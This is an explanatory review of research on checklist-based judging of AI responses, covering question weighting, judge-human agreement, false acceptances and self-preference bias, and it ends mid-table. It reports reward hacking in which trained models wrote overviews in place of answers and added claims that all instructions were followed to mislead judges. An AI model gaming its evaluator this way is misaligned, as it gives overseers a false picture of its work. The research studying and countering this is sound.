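Suppose the questions about Chinese books and the number ten each have a weight of 100, and the question about Shakespeare's tone has a weight of 75. A plain list of ten Chinese books that scores 100, 100 and 0 has a weighted average of 73. A list in Shakespeare's tone that scores 95 on every question averages 95, so it becomes the accepted response and the plain list becomes the rejected one.

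Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Work*, propose weighting each question instead by how well it separates the candidate responses. Questions that help to choose between responses then get more weight, whether or not they matter most to the user.

Finally, Viswanathan and colleagues keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question and use them for DPO. The two book lists differ by 95 points on tone, so that pair would probably stay. The exact rule seems to matter little. Choosing pairs by their overall difference worked about as well, except when the researchers discarded 90% of the data, which hurt the trained model under either rule.

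This method only ranks two responses, unlike a filter that requires every answer to be yes. If the other response were a plain list of nine books, the plain list of ten would be accepted even though it lacks the Shakespearean tone. That pair is still useful for DPO because the accepted response is closer to what the prompt asked for, but the list of ten would be a bad example for supervised fine-tuning.

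### Do checklists beat reward models?

Viswanathan and colleagues compared their method with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, which are trained to give a response a single score for its quality. They also used the same 72B judge without a checklist, averaging 25 overall scores for each response.

| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Same judge, no checklist | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
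| IFEval (all constraints met) | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) | 36.2 | 37.1 | 33.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

The comparison with the same judge is the most informative because it comes closest to isolating the checklist's effect. The checklist version did better on all five benchmarks, by 3.6 to 8.0 points, while the judge without a checklist left the model no better than before, and usually worse. One example suggests why. The 7B model once produced a jumble of several languages when asked to translate a greeting into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave this 100, the same score as a correct translation, but it gave the jumble 0 when it had to answer specific questions.

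The comparison isn't perfect, because the checklist version also has code checks and collects 25 scores per question instead of 25 for the whole response. But most of the gain remained without the code checks. The model still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, 3.5 points more than with the judge alone.

The checklist did better than the reward models on all three tests of constraint following. Its gain on IFEval is negligible in the table, but reaches 2.3 points under a looser scoring rule that tidies up responses before checking them. The larger gains are on benchmarks scored by a model, including InFoBench, which uses yes/no questions much like those used in training. UltraIF shows the reverse pattern, with its clearest gains on constraints checked by code.

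The checklist lost to both reward models on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, and narrowly to Skywork on Arena-Hard. It also did worse overall on RewardBench, a test of how often a scoring method picks the response that people prefer. It was right on 88.5% of reasoning questions, against 98.1% for Skywork, and on 71.4% of safety questions, against 93.0%. The checklists did not focus on safety, and people often prefer a response for qualities that aren't specified in the instruction. The scoring method that best predicts overall preference may therefore be the wrong choice for a developer who wants a model that follows constraints.

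The results were also weaker when Viswanathan and colleagues started from the Qwen2.5-7B base model. Checklist training raised its FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat raised it to 55.8. Removing the code checks raised the checklist-trained model's FollowBench score to 55.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 19.4 to 23.1. The researchers do not explain why the code checks hurt this model. The checks may reward nonsense, since the program for the Spanish translation gave the jumble a score of 100, and a base model probably produces more such text.

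In all these experiments, the judge was about ten times the size of the model in training and had also written the checklists, so the results don't show that a model can improve by judging its own work. Access to the larger model wasn't enough by itself, since fine-tuning the 7B model on the 72B model's responses lowered its IFEval score to 64.1. In the published version, Viswanathan and colleagues also report improvements to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct, so the benefit isn't limited to Qwen models.

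### Overviews instead of answers

In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that training on checklists sometimes led models to write a high-level overview of a response instead of the response. A model asked for ten Chinese books might describe a list that covers ten Chinese classics in Elizabethan language, without naming any of the books. A lenient judge could accept that description as satisfying each question. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the score is meant to measure.

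The researchers responded by adding the same requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. The response must directly address the request without unnecessary or off-topic information, and its tone must suit the context.

This question breaks the researchers' rules because it is compound and subjective, but it covers whether the response does the basic task, which narrow questions leave out. UltraIF's checklists have no such question. If the only question for "What is the meaning of life?" is whether the answer has five paragraphs, a five-paragraph essay on gardening could pass unless the judge also considered the instruction.

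### When checklists don't help

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) tested whether checklists make judge models agree more closely with people. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways, including shorter, longer and more specific versions. Eight judge models then compared pairs of responses or rated single responses from 1 to 5. When given a checklist, the judge answered each question before giving its overall verdict.

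The researchers suspected that a judge needs a checklist only when its verdict is uncertain. They ran each judge ten times without a checklist, then applied one only where the verdicts varied. For comparisons, this selective use produced statistically significant improvements in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B benefited from all six types, while four of the other judges benefited from none. No way of writing the questions was consistently best, but having no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges.

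Selective use of checklists brought no significant improvement for ratings of single responses. This may be due as much to the human ratings as to the checklists. The people who labelled the pairs agreed more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between the raters of single responses was only 0.35 on easy instructions and 0.52 on hard ones. When raters disagree with one another, a judge can't agree closely with all of them, whatever checklist it uses.

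Furuhashi and colleagues also removed questions one at a time to see whether the ratings of a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved closer to the human ratings or further away. Among the most helpful questions, 57% were about something stated in the instruction. Another 28% were about something important that was only implied, which would count as a flaw in the XIFBench audit. A strict rule against questions about anything implied could therefore remove some useful ones.

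In the checklists that made agreement worse, about 40% of the questions were harmful, though usually only slightly. The researchers read the most harmful ones and judged more than 85% of them reasonable. Of those, 77% overlapped with questions people had written. The researchers take this as a sign that the human ratings are inconsistent, but the small judge may also have answered good questions wrongly, which would produce the same result.

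These findings are a weaker objection to filtering than they may seem, because Furuhashi and colleagues measured agreement with humans' overall opinion, while a constraint filter checks whether a response meets each constraint. A question about word count can be essential to a filter even if human raters barely care about the answer.

Bad questions are a more serious problem. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, asked two 8B models to write checklists for pairs of responses in which the worse one had the more attractive style. They trained a judge from each model and had GPT-5 rate the checklists. They then measured how often each judge picked the better response on 300 pairs that each had a good and a bad checklist.

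| Checklist | Tulu3-8B judge | Qwen3-8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A low-quality checklist made both judges about 11 percentage points less accurate than having none, and Tulu3 did worse than a coin toss. The effect of quality is probably smaller than the table shows, because GPT-5 rated a checklist partly on whether it distinguished the better response from the worse one, which favours checklists that point to the right answer. But the results for random checklists don't depend on those ratings, and they suggest small models gain little from questions they write themselves.

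Across four benchmarks, the 8B Tulu3 judge's average accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.8% when it used checklists it had written itself, but rose to 70.4% with checklists from a 32B model. The Qwen3 judge averaged 74.7% without a checklist, 75.6% with its own and 78.4% with the larger model's.

Kawabata and Sugawara propose training the judge to reject misleading checklists. They label a checklist helpful if it moves a model towards the known better response, and misleading if it moves the model away. One copy of the model learns to write helpful checklists. Another learns to recognize misleading ones and judge without them. With Qwen3, as the share of bad checklists rose from 10% to 90%, this judge's accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, while an ordinary judge's fell from 73% to 52%. The method requires pairs with a known better response, and the weaker Tulu3 judge sometimes seemed to reject useful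 checklists.

Dash and colleagues measured how much the choice of questions affects a trained model. They used reinforcement learning to train Cohere's Command R7B, a small model, and rewarded each response for the share of its checklist that it passed. They kept the same judge and varied the source of the checklists. Training raised the model's IFEval score from 73.9% to 75.1% with checklists it had written itself beforehand, to 82.4% with checklists from DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model, and to 85.9% with the dataset's true constraints as the questions.

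How much a checklist helped also depended on the judge. With a 20B judge, training on checklists gave an IFEval score of 84.2%, compared with 80.8% for training on a single verdict about the whole response. With a 120B judge, the single verdict did slightly better, at 85.6% against 85.0%. Weak judges seem to benefit most from having a task broken into questions, but weak models are also the least able to write good questions, which is a problem for a developer who wants one small model to do everything.

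## How often do automated verdicts agree with human ones?

Even a good evaluation question is useful only if the judge model answers it correctly. Researchers test this by asking people the same questions about the same responses and comparing the answers. On clearly worded questions, the best judge models of 2026 agree with human labels about as often as individual people do. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small model that judged its own responses in UltraIF, agrees with them much less often.

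### Measures of agreement

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human label. It can be high even for a judge that never detects a failure, so researchers often report other measures too.

Balanced accuracy gives met and unmet constraints equal weight:

(share of met constraints marked met + share of unmet constraints marked unmet) ÷ 2.

A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%, as does one that guesses at random.

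Cohen's kappa compares two sets of verdicts and allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two sides would match if each gave the same number of yeses but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more people. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect.

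Suppose people have checked 1,000 constraints and found that 900 were met and 100 were not. Two judges then answer the same questions:

| | Judge that always answers yes | Judge that checks |
|---|---|---|
| Met, marked met | 900 | 810 |
| Met, marked unmet (false rejection) | 0 | 90 |
| Unmet, marked met (false acceptance) | 100 | 10 |
| Unmet, marked unmet | 0 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 90% |
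| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

The two judges are equally accurate, but the first is useless as a filter because it removes nothing. The second catches 90 of the 100 failures.

Kappa also depends on the mix of met and unmet constraints. If half the constraints were unmet, the second judge would have a kappa of 0.80 without being any more accurate. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

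### An early test on InFoBench

In 2024, Qin and colleagues introduced the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR) for their InFoBench benchmark. It is the share of all evaluation questions answered yes. If one response meets all three of its requirements and another meets five of eight, the DRFR is 8 ÷ 11, or 73%, although only one of the two responses is fully correct. A small deviation counts as a no. For example, if a request asks for one-sentence hotel reviews, a single review with two sentences makes the answer no.

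The researchers also tested whether people judge more consistently with yes/no questions than with 1-to-5 scores. They collected responses from five models to 50 instructions. Three language-processing experts first scored each response from 1 to 5, then answered the yes/no questions about it. For each method, the researchers used each expert's scores to decide which of two responses was better, or whether they tied. Agreement among the experts on these comparisons, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.53 with yes/no questions and 0.28 with 1-to-5 scores.

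These kappas measure agreement about which response was better, not about individual answers. The experts also always answered the yes/no questions second, so already knowing the responses may have made them more consistent. But the gap is large, and it appeared for both easy and hard instructions.

Qin and colleagues then compared cheaper sources of verdicts with the experts' majority vote. GPT-4 received the questions one at a time, with its earlier answers still visible.

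| Source of verdicts | Match with experts, easy instructions | Hard instructions | All | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93% | 87% | 89% | $19 |
| Paid online workers | 90% | 81% | 84% | $188 |
| The three experts | – | – | – | $1,416 |

This result helped make GPT-4 a standard judge, but 89% accuracy is less impressive if most of the correct answers were yes. When GPT-4 later scored six models on the full benchmark, it judged that they met 78% to 89% of the requirements. If the share was similar in the expert sample, a judge that always answered yes would have been nearly as accurate as GPT-4. The share was probably lower, because the five models in that sample included Alpaca-7B, an early and weak model.

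Small errors on individual questions also changed the overall result. Rankings based on GPT-4's answers matched those based on the experts' answers for only 59% of response pairs. Most mismatches involved a tie, and GPT-4 reversed the experts' order in only 3% of pairs.

### Judging long reports and coding sessions

A more recent test, RuVerBench, uses human labels throughout. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built it from 2,458 evaluation questions, 1,615 about research reports written by AI systems and 843 about records of AI systems working on software. Two groups of people independently answered every question and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers rechecked the rest to settle the final labels.

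The table shows balanced accuracy against those labels for some of the 18 models tested, most of them in the versions available in spring 2026.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators (average) | 94.5 | 90.5 |

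The best judge in each domain scores within about a point of the human average. That average slightly overstates how well people do, because both groups' answers helped determine the final labels.

LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct did little better than guessing on research reports. This result may not apply to UltraIF's responses, because the texts are so different. The research reports average 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the coding sessions 49,400, while a chat response often has only a few hundred. Llama also answered without the long reasoning phase that the other models used. When a model's output contained no readable verdict, the researchers assigned one at random, which would also pull a weak model's score towards 50.

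Qwen3.5-9B is only slightly larger than the Llama model, but it scored 88.1 on the research reports, less than a point below the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and a developer who can only run a small judge may gain a lot by choosing a newer one.

The questions were also unusually clear, because Peng and colleagues removed any that called for subjective preference, combined several conditions or depended on missing information. Real checklists contain such questions, and judges probably do worse on them.

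### Judging chat responses

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the filtering case because it tests judges on ordinary chat responses. It took instructions and evaluation questions from existing benchmarks, including InFoBench. People had written or checked all the questions. For each instruction, one of nine open models wrote a response.

The researchers labelled most of the data with models, in three steps:

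1. Four strong judges answered each response's full checklist. The researchers discarded every question on which all four agreed.
2. The same judges answered the disputed questions again, one at a time. If they now agreed, their answer became the label and the question joined the Easy set.
3. For the remaining questions, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' explanations and gave their own verdicts. If these matched, the question joined the Hard set. Otherwise the researchers discarded it.

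This left 2,034 Easy and 1,452 Hard questions from a pool of 20,685. Strong judges at first disagreed even on the Easy questions, so the scores below are probably lower than the same judges would get on a normal mix. All the scores are balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.8 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 82.9 | – |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
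| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 |
| o3 | – | 84.8 |

The Hard scores need careful interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four judges whose disagreements defined the set, so the set contains an unusually large share of its mistakes. This lowers its score, while o3's score is inflated because o3 helped set the labels. The labels are also imperfect. People who checked 160 of them from across the benchmark agreed with 85% (kappa 0.70), so a judge that contradicts a label is sometimes right.

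UltraIF's 8B supervisor did better than its 70B one on some benchmarks, but probably not because it was the better judge. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a later version of the 70B model, had an Easy score 19 points higher than the 8B model's. That strengthens the case that the 8B model's responses were easier to imitate.

### How often do people agree?

A judge can't be expected to match human labels more closely than careful people match one another. That limit varies with the material.

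*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies automated judges of AI-made spreadsheets, presentations and other files. It compares them against a high human standard: two practising investment bankers answered 2,464 questions about these files, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found much lower agreement when comparing four judge models with experts on more than 3,400 verdicts about professional tasks. With the researchers' own prompt, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.58. The researchers also had non-experts re-answer 367 of the questions.

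| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two bankers, on files | 92.1% | 0.82 |
| Two groups of annotators, on RuVerBench | 90.4% | 0.81 |
| Non-experts with experts, on 367 professional questions | 64.0% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 mini with experts, on the same 367 questions | 72.5% | 0.46 |

On the professional questions, GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts more often than the non-experts did. A good judge model may therefore be a better choice than a non-expert for checking specialist constraints. But the model still disagreed with the experts on more than a quarter of the questions. Its kappa on the full set was 0.58, so these 367 questions seem to have been harder than average.

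The low human agreement also limits what a developer can learn from a quick manual check. If the people checking a filter's verdicts don't understand the subject, a disagreement may be their mistake.

### Training a judge on human labels

Training a judge on human verdicts can help it agree with people more often. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, did this at Meta with Llama 4 Maverick. Experts answered every question on each response's checklist and gave a reason for each answer. One question was whether the headings were bold, italic and underlined, and the expert answered no because they were only bold.

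The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 prompts to reproduce the experts' answers and reasons. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, rewarding it for the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'.

Agreement was measured with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For the answer of interest, such as "unmet", F1 combines the share of truly unmet cases that a judge finds with the share of its "unmet" verdicts that are correct.

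| Judge | F1 against expert labels |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, before training | 0.515 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, without this training | 0.723 |

Training helped a lot, but it only brought Maverick level with o3-mini, an existing reasoning model. A developer with access to a good reasoning model may find it cheaper to use that than to pay for thousands of expert checks. The trained judge is more useful to a developer who must use one particular model.

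He and colleagues also found that a judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses can overstate its reliability once another model is trained to satisfy it. In early runs, the model being trained learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which sometimes misled the untrained judge. The trained judge was harder to mislead. The researchers also added two questions to every checklist, asking whether the response was free of such self-praise and whether it was complete. Viswanathan and colleagues had similarly responded to reward hacking in their own work by applying one requirement to every response.

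The judge and the model in training both started from Llama 4 Maverick, so the setup is close to self-judging, except that the judge had learned from people. The model's score on the AdvancedIF benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, with o3-mini judging the final test.

### Which constraints do judges get wrong?

Pan and colleagues sorted their questions by type and found that judges did not simply do well on format and badly on tone. The table gives the plain accuracy of four judges.

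| Type of constraint | Example | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Friendly and engaging throughout | 79.4 | 87.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Role or persona | A painfully shy 11-year-old | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 77.6 |
| Topic | Four questions about Greek mythology | 72.9 | 83.5 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| Format | A travel video script | 75.9 | 86.1 | 66.8 | 84.9 |
| Number | At least three clues in each explanation | 78.6 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 88.6 |
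| Order | Oldest publication first | 80.0 | 94.7 | 61.3 | 89.3 |
| All types | – | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |

Questions about tone were no harder than average for three of the judges, and GPT-4o did better on them than on any other type. Questions about personas were harder, perhaps because it is less clear what counts as staying in character. This suggests that in UltraIF's example, a judge could be fairly reliable about Shakespeare's tone but might be less reliable if the request were to answer as Shakespeare.

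The judges also differed in their weaknesses. On questions about order, gpt-oss-120b was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-4o only 61.3%. GPT-4o, despite its overall reputation, is therefore a poor check on these constraints, which are simple to state and sometimes simple to program. Several judges were also weak on format, which Pan and colleagues recommend checking with code where possible.

Peng and colleagues examined incorrect verdicts from leading judge models and found two common mistakes. One is partial satisfaction, where the judge accepts a response that meets only part of the requirement. In one example, a coding assistant had a hidden instruction not to reveal secrets or mention the rule. The assistant refused to show a secret key but told the user about the rule. The judge was asked whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions, and it answered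 yes because the assistant had kept the key secret.

The other mistake is requirement expansion, in which the judge adds a condition that isn't in the question, such as a particular wording. This leads to false rejections, which harm a filter less than the false acceptances that come from partial satisfaction.

A judge's strictness can change with the task. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding sessions, often treating optional steps as required, but more permissive about research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was more permissive about coding and strict about facts and formatting in reports. A judge that was strict in a published test may therefore not be strict on a developer's own data.

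A stricter prompt can make a judge more or less accurate. When Peng and colleagues told judges to accept only explicit and complete fulfilment, Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy on coding sessions rose by 11.8 points, while that of the stronger Kimi K2.6 fell by 9.2. On research reports, the same instruction changed scores by no more than 4 points. The experiment used only a fifth of the benchmark, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

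### One question at a time or the whole checklist?

UltraIF's judge answers the whole checklist in a single call and writes a short explanation before each verdict. Pan and colleagues tested both of these design choices on a sample of Easy and Hard questions, again reporting balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Explanation first? | One question per call | Whole checklist in one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 69.0 | 61.0 |
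| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes | 77.4 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 75.5 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 82.2 | 70.4 |

Explanations raised every score by 7 to 9 points, which supports UltraIF's use of them. Answering the whole checklist at once lowered scores by 7 to 12 points.

The benchmark exaggerates the second effect, especially for GPT-4.1, which was one of the four judges that labelled the Easy set one question at a time. Questions also entered the benchmark only if they had caused disagreement in a whole-checklist call. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had no part in the labelling, so its gap of 7 to 8 points is a better guide, though probably still too large.

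Other studies found that the effect of grouping questions depends on the material. On the research reports in RuVerBench, grouping made little consistent difference. On the coding sessions, every judge did worse with four or five questions per call, often by more than 10 points. Dücker and colleagues tested a judge called Gandalf, which can open files and run code before it answers. Its F1 for unmet criteria was 0.858 with 64 questions per session, peaked at 0.880 with 16 and fell slightly to 0.870 with four. Using four questions instead of 64 raised the cost from about $10 to $72.

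Chat responses are short, so rereading one for each question takes relatively little compute. A filter that generates several responses to each of 100,000 instructions would still need millions of extra calls if its checklists were long. Asking questions in small groups may be a reasonable compromise, but none of these studies tested group sizes on ordinary chat responses.

The way a judge receives the questions also affects how many constraints it marks as met. Pan and colleagues had three judges check the same responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With the whole checklist in one call and no explanations, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the constraints as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. When the judges answered the questions separately and explained their answers, the range across all three narrowed to between 62% and 74%. A pass rate such as UltraIF's 85% therefore depends partly on the choice of judge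 and the format of the call.

### Does voting help?

Taking a majority vote over several runs reduces the random variation in a judge's answers, as averaging repeated scores does. In tests by Peng and colleagues, voting improved balanced accuracy in both domains, with larger gains on coding sessions. Three to five votes gave most of the improvement.

But a judge's mistakes may not be random. Tkachenko and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini eight times on the same questions, and its verdicts agreed with one another on 97.2% of them. Its kappa with the experts was only 0.58, so it must have repeated most of its disagreements with them across runs, and a majority vote would have changed very few verdicts.

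Combining votes from different judges can help if the judges make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that, on average, only 16% overlapped on research reports and 21% on coding sessions. That suggests a mixed panel could correct many individual errors.

Judges seem more likely to share an error when one of them makes it confidently. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases that another kind of judge had confidently got wrong. They repeated the mistake in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121, so a panel can agree unanimously on a wrong verdict for this kind of error.

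A simple majority also did badly on the hardest questions in RubricEval. Four strong judges matched the human label 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but when they disagreed, their majority was right only 69.5% of the time, worse than o3 alone at 79.9%. Accuracy on these disagreements rose to 85.4% when two reasoning models reviewed the four judges' explanations and were required to agree. Agreement among judges is therefore a useful sign of which verdicts to trust, but majority voting is a poor way to resolve their disagreements.

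### Why average agreement hides false acceptances

The error that matters most to a filter is false acceptance, but average agreement barely reflects it when most constraints are met. Suppose that 90% of constraints are met and a judge correctly passes 98% of those, but catches only half of the unmet ones. Its accuracy is

(0.9 × 0.98) + (0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.93.

A report of 93% agreement would sound reassuring, although the judge lets through half of all failures.

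Dücker and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating F1 for unmet criteria. In their data, a judge that always answered "met" would be right 66.3% of the time but would have an F1 of zero. Gandalf reached an F1 of 0.864 and gave the wrong verdict on 9.2% of all criteria. These figures imply that it accepted about 13% of unmet criteria and rejected about 7% of met ones.

*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge attempts to combine conflicting versions of a program. On 292 attempts with human labels, the judge accepted no bad ones but rejected 64 good ones.

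| Judge | Accuracy | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes, with 90% of constraints met | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Gandalf, on bankers' files | 91% | 13% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, on merged code | 78% | 0% | 35% |

The judge of merged code has the lowest accuracy but would add the fewest faulty examples to a dataset. It would also reject a third of the good examples, which a developer would have to replace. Its result of accepting no bad merges may be partly luck, since it accepted two of only four in a separate sample.

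Even F1 and balanced accuracy can miss a change that matters to a filter. When Dücker and colleagues gave Gandalf general guidance about the field's conventions, its F1 did not measurably change, but it caught 2.4 percentage points more of the unmet criteria and raised more false alarms. That tradeoff would usually improve a filter.

LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct has a balanced accuracy of 63.8% on RubricEval's Easy set, but a model with that score could accept very different shares of unmet constraints. If it accepted 90% of the met constraints, it would also accept 62% of the unmet ones. If it accepted only 70% of the met constraints, it would accept 42% of the unmet ones. To estimate how much faulty data remains after filtering, a developer needs the false-acceptance rate and the share of constraints that are unmet.

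The false-acceptance rate is harder to measure than average agreement. If 90% of constraints are met, a random sample of 100 verdicts contains only about 10 unmet constraints, too few for a precise estimate. Human mistakes also affect it more. Suppose people check 900 met and 100 unmet constraints and wrongly label 2% of the met ones as unmet, but make no other mistakes. They label 118 constraints unmet, 18 of them wrongly. A perfect judge would pass those 18 and appear to have a false-acceptance rate of 15%.

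A developer also needs to measure the agreement rate on responses from the model that the filter will check. Most of the verdicts in these studies are on responses from models other than the judge, so they can't show whether a judge is more lenient towards its own.

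## Does a model pass its own failures more often than other models'?

Most models pass their own failures more often than other models' failures, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the task. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models answer yes/no questions about their own responses and one another's. When the questions covered simple constraints such as "no commas", most models passed their own failures only slightly more often. On programming problems, several did so much more often, and GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. Part of that gap exists because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot.

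### The self-preference ratio

Pombal and colleagues compare two false-acceptance rates for the same judge:

self-preference ratio = false-acceptance rate on the judge's own output ÷ average false-acceptance rate on unrelated models' output.

Suppose a judge passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures. Its ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5, so a failure is 50% more likely to pass if the judge wrote it. The absolute difference is 10 percentage points.

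General leniency doesn't raise the ratio, because it increases both rates. A judge that passes 90% of every model's failures, including its own, has a ratio of 1, although it is nearly useless as a filter. Extreme leniency also limits how high the ratio can go. A judge that passes 90% of other models' failures can't have a ratio above 1.11, because it can't pass more than 100% of its own.

The ratio counts only failures, so a good model doesn't get a higher ratio just because more of its responses deserve a yes. "Unrelated" excludes models from the judge's own family, such as other sizes of the same model, because the judge may favour them too.

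But the ratio doesn't account for how obvious a failure is. If a strong model's few mistakes are subtle and other models' mistakes are blatant, the strong model will have a ratio above 1 even if it treats all text alike.

### Twelve models, three benchmarks

The 12 models came from five families: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Each model responded to every prompt and then judged every model's responses, including its own, one question at a time.

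| Benchmark | Material | What each question asks | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 prompts | Does the response meet this constraint? | A program |
| LiveCodeBench | 177 programming problems | Does the code pass this test? (5,685 tests) | Running the code |
| HealthBench | 5,000 medical conversations | Does the response meet this criterion? (48,562 criteria) | Majority vote of five judge models |

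HealthBench has the weakest ground truth. Doctors' labels would have been better, but none existed for these responses, so Pombal and colleagues used a panel of large models, one from each family. A mistake shared by most of the panel counts as correct. The panel also makes self-preference look smaller, because each judge's family has a vote. When the researchers removed the OpenAI model from the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120b's from 1.00 to 1.26.

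The table gives each judge's self-preference ratio, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets. A ratio is statistically significant if its interval excludes 1.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 [1.00, 1.06] | 1.54 [1.38, 1.73] | 1.16 [1.14, 1.17] |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 [0.95, 1.11] | 0.97 [0.93, 1.01] | 1.03 [1.01, 1.05] |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 [1.02, 1.14] | 1.03 [0.97, 1.08] | 1.10 [1.08, 1.12] |
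| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 [0.91, 1.20] | 1.17 [1.14, 1.20] | 0.80 [0.79, 0.82] |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 [0.98, 1.27] | 1.34 [1.30, 1.38] | 0.71 [0.69, 0.73] |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 [0.92, 1.20] | 2.21 [2.03, 2.42] | 0.96 [0.95, 0.98] |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 [0.93, 1.15] | 1.08 [0.99, 1.18] | 1.06 [1.04, 1.08] |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 [1.11, 1.48] | 0.83 [0.62, 1.07] | 1.12 [1.07, 1.18] |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 [0.81, 1.85] | 5.97 [4.91, 7.18] | 1.00 [0.94, 1.06] |
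| GPT-5 | 1.47 [0.48, 2.53] | 20.15 [16.57, 24.58] | 1.54 [1.44, 1.64] |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 [0.88, 1.44] | 1.71 [1.57, 1.85] | 0.90 [0.86, 0.93] |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 [0.64, 1.32] | 1.78 [1.58, 1.99] | 0.93 [0.86, 1.01] |

### IFEval: small ratios, lenient judges

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios are above 1, but only those of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B are statistically significant. GPT-5 has the highest ratio, 1.47, but it broke only 32 constraints and passed 7 of those failures as a judge. If it had passed 5, its ratio would have been about 1.05.

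The false-acceptance rates behind the ratios are more worrying. The table shows them for seven of the judges.

| Judge | IFEval, own failures | IFEval, unrelated models' | LiveCodeBench, own failures | LiveCodeBench, unrelated models' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.9% | 87.6% | 52.3% | 50.9% |
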